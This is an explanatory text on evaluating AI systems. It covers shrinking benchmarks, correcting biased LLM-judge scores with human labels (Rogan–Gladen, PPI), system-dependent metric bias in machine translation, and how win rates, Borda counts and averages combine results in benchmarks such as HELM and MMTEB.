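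### Does a better ranking mean better scores?

Rank agreement and score accuracy usually improve together when a method reduces random error for systems like those used to build it. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions whose results were closely related to the total score but not to one another, then used a regression that could also account for combinations of answers. This produced smaller errors and better rankings than existing methods, except when they had results from very few earlier models. Their tests included two sets of document summaries as well as questions with right and wrong answers. *SparseEval* (2026) also reports lower errors and better rankings, with tau above 0.90, for models held out at random from a collection of about 5,000.

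When the new systems differ from the old ones, a smaller test set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Ndzomga studied eight benchmarks for AI agents, whose results depend on both a language model and the *scaffold*, the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of its work. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails help little in ranking the agents, but they still count towards their scores.

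Across five ways of dividing the agents into old and new, the best methods kept Spearman's correlation between 0.90 and 0.96. Score prediction was much less stable. Ndzomga measured it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents.

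The last figure suggests that unfamiliar agents are only part of the explanation, because a random fifth of the agents should resemble the rest. R², like the reliability coefficients in the first section, depends on the spread of scores as well as on the errors, and a small group can have little spread. One benchmark had only 13 agents, so a fifth of them is two or three. Mean absolute errors would be more useful to someone who needs metric values.

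Both aims are harder to meet when systems have similar scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks without running the models on them. Using a model's scores on five benchmarks, they predicted the rest of its published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a five-point margin on the true scores, the predictions preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings. That may be accurate enough to decide which tests are worth running, but an error of about 4 points is as large as the difference between A and B.

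High rank correlations are also so easy to get that they don't help much in choosing between methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested four ways of shrinking 70 benchmarks, including random selection. Averaged over all four, Spearman's correlation with the full ranking was 0.930 with 20% of the items and 0.969 with 50%. Since the leading methods all ranked models well, the study used mean absolute error as its main measure.

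A smaller test set can have a low average error and still be far off for a particular system. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task version of its benchmark that needs 17% of the usual runs. Over 25 sets of results, the short version's ranking had a tau of 0.94 with the full ranking, and its scores differed from the full scores by 2.5 points on average and by 11.1 at most. On results not used to choose the tasks, tau was 0.89 and the average error was 3.3 points. Any balanced choice of 40 tasks kept most of the order, and choosing them carefully mainly made the scores more accurate. If a buyer requires a score of 80%, an 11-point error could turn a comfortable pass into a failure while moving the system no more than a place or two in the ranking.

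## Can a biased metric still rank systems correctly?

At best, a smaller test set reproduces the full set's scores, which can themselves be wrong if the judge makes mistakes. An error that adds the same number of points to every system cancels out when systems are compared, but most judges' errors are not that uniform. A judge that accepts or rejects outputs can accept bad ones and reject good ones, and how much these mistakes change a system's score depends on how good the system is.

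### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. The judge accepts some outputs correctly and some by mistake, so for a system with true rate μ:

observed rate = sensitivity × μ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − μ)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 scores the two systems that write replies to customers, whose true rates are 80% for A and 76% for B. A's observed rate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 76%. B's is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.24, or 73.2%. The observed rates put the systems in the right order, but both are too low.

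Collecting the terms in μ shows why the order survives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × μ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is Youden's index, a common summary of how good a medical test is. The formula describes a straight line with slope J. If sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and are the same for every system, a better system always gets a higher observed rate. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so every system gets the same rate. If they add up to less than 1, the order reverses, but swapping the judge's labels then gives a usable judge (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022, *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*).

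The line also puts the systems' scores closer together than their true rates. This judge scores A too low, but it would give a system with a true rate of 30% a score of 41%. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out only for a system with a true rate of about 67%. The difference between A and B shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, so this judge gets their order right but not the size of the difference. The lenient judge in the first section got both right.

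A smaller gap is also harder to detect. With perfect grading, the evaluator needed 580 shared items to detect that A is better than B. With this judge, they need about 2,690, assuming the judge's mistakes on the two replies to a message are independent.

### When error rates differ between systems

If the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 on B's outputs alone, B's observed rate becomes 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24, or 78%, and B overtakes A. Any specificity below 0.68 on B's outputs reverses the order. A rise in sensitivity on those outputs from 0.90 to 0.94 would also reverse it on its own. A change in sensitivity has a larger effect than the same change in specificity because most of B's replies are acceptable.

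One possible cause is *self-preference*, a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites two earlier studies that observed it, and proves that a judge can favour systems that resemble it without recognising which system wrote an output.

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and marks other systems' answers correct if they match its own. System A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and system B gets the same 70 right plus 6 more. If a system and the judge are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they gave the same answer, so A matches the judge on 90 questions and B on 94. The judge ranks B above A, even though A answers more questions correctly, because it marks a system wrong whenever the system is right and the judge is not.

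That proof requires every system to correctly answer all the questions that the judge answers correctly. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU. The judge was 79% accurate, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Gemma 4 31B, a judge from the same family, put it 11.5 points behind, and the unrelated Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. The test covered only one pair of models and used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that self-preference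 is rare in judgements of writing.

### System dependence in machine translation

Older automatic metrics have the same problem. Von Däniken and colleagues (2022) used a cut-off score to convert the output of BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, into yes-or-no judgements. The error rates differed between three translation systems, so they recommend estimating error rates separately for each system. *Favi-Score* (2024), from the same group, reports that every metric it tested favoured some systems relative to human preferences.

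Many metrics give a number on a scale, so they have no sensitivity or specificity. For these, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, propose a measure called SysDep:

1. Pool the outputs of all systems and fit a rising curve that gives the average human score for each metric score.
2. Use the curve to predict each system's average human score from its metric scores.
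3. Subtract the system's actual average human score. A positive result means that the metric overrates the system.
4. Subtract the smallest of these results from the largest.

They applied it to the 2023 WMT translation contest, in which experts scored translations using the MQM method. A score of 0 means no errors, and worse translations have more negative scores. On Chinese-to-English translation, the experts gave the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, an average of −2.10, while the curve for a leading metric, XCOMET, predicted −2.92. For the worst system, NLLB-Greedy, the experts' average was −6.57 and the prediction was −4.58. XCOMET underrated the best system by 0.82 and overrated the worst by 2.00, so its SysDep is 2.82. It also ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th out of 15 instead of last.

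| Translation | Range of human averages | Lowest SysDep of any metric | XCOMET | BLEU | Scores based on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Hebrew to English | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chinese to English | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The last column is a dummy metric that scores each system based on its name, plus random noise. Its SysDep is roughly what a useless metric would get, and BLEU's comes close. To check that chance didn't explain the results, the researchers split individual systems' ratings in half and treated the halves as different systems. The resulting SysDep values were lower than any metric's for Hebrew and Chinese, but not always for German, which had fewer ratings.

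However, a high SysDep doesn't prove that a metric treats systems unequally. Suppose the yes-or-no judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 on every system, and the evaluator pools A with a system C whose replies are acceptable 50% of the time. Predictions from the pooled data are 72% for A and 58% for C, which gives a SysDep of 15 points. Yet the judge has the same error rates on both systems and ranks them correctly. The predictions are wrong because a reply that the judge accepts is more likely to be acceptable if it comes from A.

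On real data, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, ranked all 12 English-to-German systems in the same order as the experts did, with a SysDep of 2.6. SysDep is therefore a better indicator of errors in estimated metric values than of errors in ranking.

### Validating a metric for the use it will have

Researchers usually check whether a metric ranks systems correctly by calculating its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that it orders as people do. In the averages that von Däniken and colleagues publish, XCOMET orders 95 of 105 pairs correctly for Chinese, 62 of 66 for German and 61 of 66 for Hebrew, or 92% overall.

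In the same averages for Chinese-to-English translation, when two systems' XCOMET scores differed by more than 0.012, the metric always put them in the same order as people did (80 of 80 pairs). It ordered only 15 of the 25 closer pairs correctly, so a developer whose new version gains 0.01 can't conclude much from that.

No single gap is safe for every language, though. XCOMET misranked systems with gaps as large as 0.008 for Hebrew and 0.022 for German. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from errors in the experts' scores, because human averages are estimates too.

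Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how close a metric's scores are to the correct values. GEMBA-MQM ordered 61 of 66 pairs of Hebrew-to-English systems correctly, but its scores were 3.5 points too low on average. ONLINE-A, for example, averaged −1.4 from the experts and −3.9 from the metric. For English to German, the average error was only 0.7 points, so checking the scores there wouldn't have revealed the problem with Hebrew to English.

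Checking levels requires *calibration*, which means comparing the metric's values with human values on the same scale. Correlation is the more common check on individual outputs, but it doesn't test levels, because adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. XCOMET's scores for individual Chinese-to-English translations had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores, which is very high for this task, but the metric still overrated NLLB-Greedy.

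A judge's rate of agreement with people can mislead in both ways. A judge that accepts everything agrees with people on 80% of A's replies and 76% of B's, but gives both systems 100%. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement rate r can overestimate or underestimate a system's score by up to 1 − r. Without further assumptions, the order is certain only for systems more than 2(1 − r) apart. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. That rate would guarantee the order only of systems more than 30 points apart. A and B are 4 points apart, so agreement would have to exceed 98% to guarantee their order. These are worst cases, and XCOMET's results show that metrics often do better.

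Small errors in metric values can still reverse the order of two close systems, as the first section showed. The order stays correct if the bias on every system is less than half the smallest gap between systems.

Agreement between automatic metrics doesn't validate a ranking either, because the metrics may share the same error. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* compared how metrics rank systems on individual items in nine datasets. On average, two automatic metrics ranked 20% of pairs differently, while an automatic and a human metric ranked 35% differently.

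### Correcting a level with human labels

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first formula for the true rate:

μ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

For A this gives (0.76 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 80%, and for B (0.732 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 76%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

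In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both this sample and the main test. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so a weak judge produces very wide intervals.

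*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects the judge's average directly. It is the same idea as the AIPW correction in the previous section, with the judge's verdicts as the predictions. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge accepts 76% of a very large number of A's replies. People grade a random 500 of them and accept 79%, while the judge accepts 75% of the same 500. The estimate adds this 4-point difference to the judge's 76%, giving 80%. A weighted version, PPI++, starts from the human rate of 79% and adds only part of the 1-point gap between the judge's two rates. That part shrinks as the judge gets weaker, and with a useless judge the estimate stays at 79%.

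Here is how precisely each method would estimate A's level from 500 human labels, if the judge has the error rates above and can grade as many replies as needed:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 points |
| Simple PPI | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 2.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need at least 89% on both for the method to do better than those labels for a system like A. They estimated the error rates of seven language-model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

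In each of 100 random splits of the Arena votes, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the votes to correct GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of six models' win rates. The average bias fell close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95–99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen doesn't need labels from the system under test. If a company labelled the replies of an older, worse system, it can still use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates, as long as the rates are the same for the new system. PPI would give a biased answer with these labels, because its correction depends on how many replies are acceptable. Error rates can vary between kinds of output, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimation method that allows for this.

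### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. This limit applies when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested system's own score, which is usually the case when a developer tests a new model that is better than the available judges.

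Suppose 95% of a system's outputs are acceptable and the judge classifies 95% of all outputs correctly. It catches half of the failures, or 2.5% of all outputs, and wrongly rejects another 2.5%. The observed acceptance rate is exactly right, but half of the judge's rejections are mistakes. The judge's errors are as common as the failures the evaluator wants to count, and the evaluator would still need about 78% of the labels required without the judge.

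A judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half under the condition above. For A and the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, ρ² is 0.43, so estimating A's level to within 2 points takes about 880 labels instead of 1,537. The judge saves less than half the labels even though it judges 88% of A's replies correctly, which makes it better at judging than A is at writing.

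In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings from yes-or-no verdicts reached a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of its verdict helped a little. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to a factor of four. A judge given the correct answer, like the one in the first section, could save much more.

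A metric also appears to replace more human ratings if the evaluator treats its error rates as known. In calculations by von Däniken and colleagues in 2022, 2,500 human ratings of each system were enough to detect a difference of 2.7 points. Adding 10,000 ratings from a metric with 70% accuracy lowered the detectable difference to 2.0 points if the error rates were known, but only to 2.5 if they had to be estimated from the same 2,500 human ratings.

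### Correcting a difference

PPI can also correct the difference between two systems. For each item, the evaluator subtracts system B's score from system A's, once using the judge's verdicts and once using human labels, and applies the same formula to these differences. Each labelled item then needs two human labels, one for each system's output.

In the running example, if the judge's mistakes on the two systems' replies are independent, using the judge reduces the number of labelled items needed to detect A's lead from 580 to about 455. This is a 22% saving, compared with 43% when estimating A's level. The saving is smaller because testing both systems on the same items already removes the effect of the difficulty they share, and the judge's separate mistakes on the two replies add up.

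Using one estimate of the judge's error rates for both systems saves labels, but it can be worse than no correction if the rates differ between systems. When the judge's specificity is 0.8 on A's replies and 0.6 on B's, B's observed rate is 78%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives (0.78 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 82.9%, which increases B's false lead from 2 points to 2.9.

Fiedler found this in real data. The figures are estimates of how far Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points:

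| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

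The uncorrected estimates and those with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead every time, and all eight 95% intervals excluded zero. Separate error rates gave intervals about 100 points wide in biology, because J for Gemma 3's answers was as low as 0.09. PPI++ did best overall. It ranked the right model first in biology but overestimated its lead, and the interval with Mistral Large as judge did not contain the true value.

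Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the values differ. The values clearly differed in biology. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, but the shared correction still produced a false winner. Finding no clear difference in J therefore isn't enough to justify a shared correction when systems are close.

The check can also require more labeling than it saves. A drop in specificity from 0.80 to 0.68 on B's replies would erase A's lead. Detecting that drop with 80% probability requires about 217 unacceptable replies from each system, and people would have to label about 2,000 random replies to find them. Having people grade both systems on 580 shared items takes only 1,160 labels and needs no judge.

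### What to report

Lee and colleagues note that authors typically publish only the judge's raw rate, and ask them to give a corrected estimate instead, with an interval that covers uncertainty from both the test items and the human labels. Fiedler's 2026 checklist goes further and asks for:

- whether the result is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- whether it is one system's level or a comparison, since the two need different checks;
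- how many human labels the correction used, and whether they came from each system or from a shared set;
- which sources of chance the confidence interval includes;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and for a comparison the difference in J between the systems.

If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises authors to weaken their claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the biology questions, an author could fairly report that these judges can't show which model is better.

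## How should results on several metrics be combined?

Even when every metric is accurate, the metrics can disagree about which system is better. So can tasks, when a benchmark covers several of them and each has its own items and metric. The designers then have five main options:

- publish a table with every system's value on every metric;
- publish a separate ranking for each metric;
- average each system's values and rank the averages;
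- average each system's ranks, or its win rates against the other systems;
- set a minimum for each metric, drop any system that misses one, and rank the rest.

The publisher's three revised summarisers illustrate how much the method of combining metrics matters. The table gives the share of summaries without unsupported statements, so that higher is better on both metrics.

| Summariser | No unsupported statements | Key points covered | Average value | Average after rescaling | Average rank |
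|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99.0% | 70% | 84.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Y | 98.2% | 88% | 93.1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Z | 96.0% | 95% | 95.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

Averaging the values puts Z first, although Z makes unsupported statements at twice the rate the publisher permits. Coverage decides the result because the systems differ by 25 points on it and by only 3 on the other metric. The two scales aren't comparable, even though both metrics are percentages. An average gives a point of coverage the same weight as a point of accuracy, but the publisher doesn't consider them equally important.

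A common remedy is to rescale each metric so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. This puts Y first, but the rescaled scores depend on which systems are in the test. Suppose we add a fourth summariser that covers 80% of key points and makes unsupported statements in 34% of its summaries. X, Y and Z are then all near the top of the accuracy scale, and Z overtakes Y with a combined score of 0.95 to 0.85.

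Averaging ranks doesn't require the metrics to share a scale, but it ignores the size of the differences between systems. As an earlier section showed, it ties X, Y and Z, while requiring minimum scores leaves only Y.

| Option | Needs comparable scales | Keeps the size of differences | A third system can reorder two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of values | No | Yes | No |
| Ranking for each metric | No | No | No |
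| Average of values | Yes | Yes | No, unless rescaled |
| Average rank or win rate | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum bars, then a ranking on one metric | No | Only whether a system clears each bar | No |

### When the weakest system decides the winner

A system's *mean win rate* is the share of the other systems that it beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. Suppose three systems are evaluated on five tasks. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on the other two.

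| System | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | – |

B leads because it beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. Removing C eliminates this advantage and puts A in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

The *Borda count*, an old voting method, has the same problem. It gives a system one point for every system it beats on each task, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. Dividing by 10, the largest possible total, gives the win rates in the table. Average ranks also produce the same order, because with k systems and no ties:

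mean win rate = (k − average rank)/(k − 1)

These rules violate a condition that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, calls *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B must depend only on how each task ranks A against B. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet this condition while also producing a consistent order, putting A above B if every voter does, and not letting one voter decide everything. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adapts the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The theorem does not apply to a plain average of values, because the average uses the scores themselves and not just the rankings, and each system's average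 depends only on its own scores.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* reports a case of this problem on HELM, where the top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the smaller Cohere Medium was in the comparison. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The larger version tends to beat the smaller one at everything, while rivals beat the smaller one only some of the time, so the larger version gains more wins from the comparison.

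They also point out that a developer could exploit this. Suppose system P scores 10 on each of three tasks and system Q scores 12, 12 and 8. Q wins by 0.67 to 0.33. If P's developer enters a slightly worse copy that scores 9 on every task, P and Q tie at 0.67. With a second such copy, P leads by 0.78 to 0.67, even though Q's average score is still higher than P's.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and length of output, averaged the ranks, and then added one model. In 44 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two existing models. In world history, for example, they added Llama 2 to the 15 most accurate models. Llama 2 was less accurate than all of them, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell from third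 place to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

### Majority votes and cycles

One way to prevent irrelevant systems from affecting the order of two others is to compare those two directly and rank first whichever wins on more metrics or tasks. In the five-task example, A beats B by three tasks to two, whether or not C is included. However, majority votes can form a preference cycle, like those of the language-model judges in an earlier section.

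Gordienko and colleagues give an example from formal logic:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4. A search through different sets of metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Cycles are possible in most subjects but not necessarily frequent. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most of the sets had only three to five models, and the conditions that rule out cycles held less often in larger sets.

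Majority voting also weights every metric equally and ignores the size of each win. If two of the three metrics measure efficiency, a model can beat a much more accurate one by being slightly faster and briefer.

### Why HELM and MMTEB use different summaries

HELM has used both win rates and averages. HELM Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark from late 2023, kept the original's mean win rate. Liang, Mai and colleagues explain in *HELM Lite* that an average score is easy to understand and means something on its own. But HELM Lite graded some tasks by exact match, others by F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, and translation by BLEU. They considered an average of such different metrics "dubious semantically". A win rate makes sense whatever the units, though they acknowledge that nobody can interpret it without knowing which other models were compared.

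*HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard from December 2025, reports the mean score instead. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry give no reason for this choice, but it removes the disadvantage that Liang and colleagues acknowledged. The best model with downloadable weights has a mean score of 0.786, which will not change when other models are added. The old objection to averaging is also weaker here, because the seven tests consist mostly of exam-style questions.

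Mean scores can be compared across sets of models only if the testing conditions are the same, because changing the test can change the scores. In June 2026 the HELM Arabic team reported that a bug had left out the passages that some questions referred to, and correcting it slightly changed some scores. HELM Lite also took points off correct answers in the wrong format, which lowered the scores of models that gave wordy answers.

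Volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and leaderboards remain available, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations, so the win rates on the older ones should stop changing. Someone who runs HELM on a newer model can compare its mean score with the published ones, but adding the model to a win-rate table would change the other models' win rates.

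*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a large multilingual benchmark, uses the Borda count because earlier research had found it more robust for comparing language systems. It also reports average scores. The benchmark tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that other programs use for searching and sorting, rather than text generation. The same problem arises, though, because its tasks range from matching translated sentences to grouping documents by topic. The leading model averages 80.9 on one category of task and 22.9 on another, so a point is unlikely to mean the same on both.

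Borda counts and average scores sometimes rank models differently. On the 132 tasks of the main multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth with 830 Borda points and multilingual-e5-small ranks seventh with 784, but multilingual-e5-small has the higher average score, 55.5 compared with 52.0. As with win rates in an earlier section, this can happen when a model wins narrowly on many tasks and loses heavily on a few. A user whose work resembles those few tasks would be better off with the seventh-ranked model.

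MMTEB could also have the problem that Perlitz and colleagues found on HELM. Its 12 models include small, base and large versions of multilingual-e5, so removing one of them could change the order of the others.

### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

Averages also have a weakness, because the result depends on how widely the scores spread on each task. Zhang and Hardt compared this weakness with that of win rates. For each of 18 benchmarks, they looked for the apparently irrelevant alteration that would change the overall ranking most.

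For the seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same expected order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task has less effect on the average. For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added some of the others.

They also measured how diverse each benchmark's tasks were, on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Three of the averaging benchmarks show the range:

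| Benchmark | Diversity of tasks | Pairs of models reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Reversing 54% of pairs gives a Kendall's tau of −0.08 between the old and new rankings, so the two are practically unrelated. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, at least one model moved at least half the possible number of places.

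These are worst cases, because a program searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise almost all of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task from the average. When the program had to leave at least half of the answers unchanged, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. Seven of the eleven win-rate benchmarks also rank image generators, and some had missing results that the researchers had to estimate.

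Part of the trade-off is unavoidable for averages. If every task puts the systems in the same order, no set of positive weights can change the overall order. The more the tasks disagree, the more the overall order depends on their weights. Designers could make a ranking more stable by dropping the tasks that disagree with the rest, but those tasks measure something the others miss.

### How much should each task count?

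Even when every task has the same weight, the designers' choice of what counts as a task can affect the ranking. Suppose one system wins the first two of four datasets and another wins the last two. If the designers merge the first two datasets into one task, the first system now wins one task and loses two. HELM merges datasets in this way to avoid giving one skill too much influence. However, Perlitz and colleagues found that the merged datasets ranked models no more similarly than unrelated ones did. Counting each dataset separately reduced the rate at which the top pairs of models swapped places from 22% to 14%.

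*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) warns that a simple average is sensitive to redundant datasets and an uneven mix of tasks. Borda counts don't solve this, because each task gets one vote. In MMTEB's multilingual benchmark, 43 of the 132 tasks are classification tasks, so classification has about a third of the votes. Enevoldsen and colleagues also report an average over categories, in which the 43 classification tasks together count as much as the five tasks in the smallest category.

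A more automatic solution is to reduce the weight of tasks that resemble others. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, did this for 148 benchmarks, using developers' published scores for 354 model versions. Their method compares written descriptions of the benchmarks and gives less weight to those whose descriptions closely resemble many others. They tested it by adding copies of existing benchmarks as if they were new. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, and by 0.63 with the new weights.

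The method's benefit could reverse when developers reported different benchmarks for different models, and they had reported only about 10% of the possible scores. Lin and Lin therefore calculate separate weights for each model from the benchmarks reported for it. The new weights did no better than equal ones at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. They protect a ranking from duplicates, but the study doesn't show that they otherwise make it more accurate.

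The same issue arises for individual items. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, reanalysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 MMLU subjects. They used item response theory to give more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and they let each model's ability differ between subjects. They compared the resulting ranking with two others:

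| Compared with their ranking | Spearman's correlation | Agreement or change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of accuracy in each subject | 0.958 | 19 of the top 20 models are the same |
| Item weights that assume one ability for all subjects | 0.938 | 271 models fall by more than 1,000 places |

The large falls therefore occur between two ways of weighting questions, not between weighted and unweighted scores. The median rank of the 271 models dropped from 234 to 1,399. When the method assumed that one ability explained every subject, it gave no weight to 30% of the questions, compared with 20% when abilities could differ. The models that fell furthest had done especially well on the questions that lost their weight, in subjects such as law and elementary mathematics. The correlation can still be 0.938 despite these falls because the 271 models make up only 6% of the total.

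Some of the questions that got no weight in the preferred ranking were poor ones. Average accuracy on the zero-weight questions was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse on them. Wrong answer keys could explain both results. The data were also doubtful in ways that no weighting can correct. About 98% of the models were community variants, mostly of a few base models, so many probably had nearly equal scores and could move a long way in the ranking after a small change. Seventeen of the top 20 belonged to one series whose unusually strong results others had already questioned.

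### The case for no overall ranking

The organisers of GEM, a benchmark for text generation launched in 2021, proposed not publishing an overall ranking. One argument for this is that the best system depends on the task. GPT-4 came first overall on HELM Lite, but Palmyra X V3 was best at translation and Yi 34B at answering questions about stories, so the overall winner was a poor choice for someone who wanted a translation system. An overall ranking also gives developers a single target, and they can move up by improving on whatever its formula rewards.

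Users must choose a system whether or not the benchmark's designers combine the results. If the designers don't, many readers will average the columns themselves, knowing less than the designers about which tasks overlap or which metrics have comparable scales. A full table can also be too large to read. For 300 models and 132 tasks, it would contain 39,600 numbers.

But users don't all have to make the same choice. With a table of values, the publisher can apply its own weights and check how much they matter. Suppose it counts one point of unsupported statements as worth w points of coverage. Y has 7 points less coverage than Z but 2.2 points fewer unsupported statements, so Y is better than Z if 2.2w is greater than 7. The same calculation for X and Y gives:

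Y is best if w is between 7/2.2 and 18/0.8, or about 3.2 and 22.5

The publisher should choose Y if it considers an unsupported statement between five and twenty times as serious as a missing key point, so it doesn't need an exact weight. It couldn't have calculated this from a published average or a ranking.

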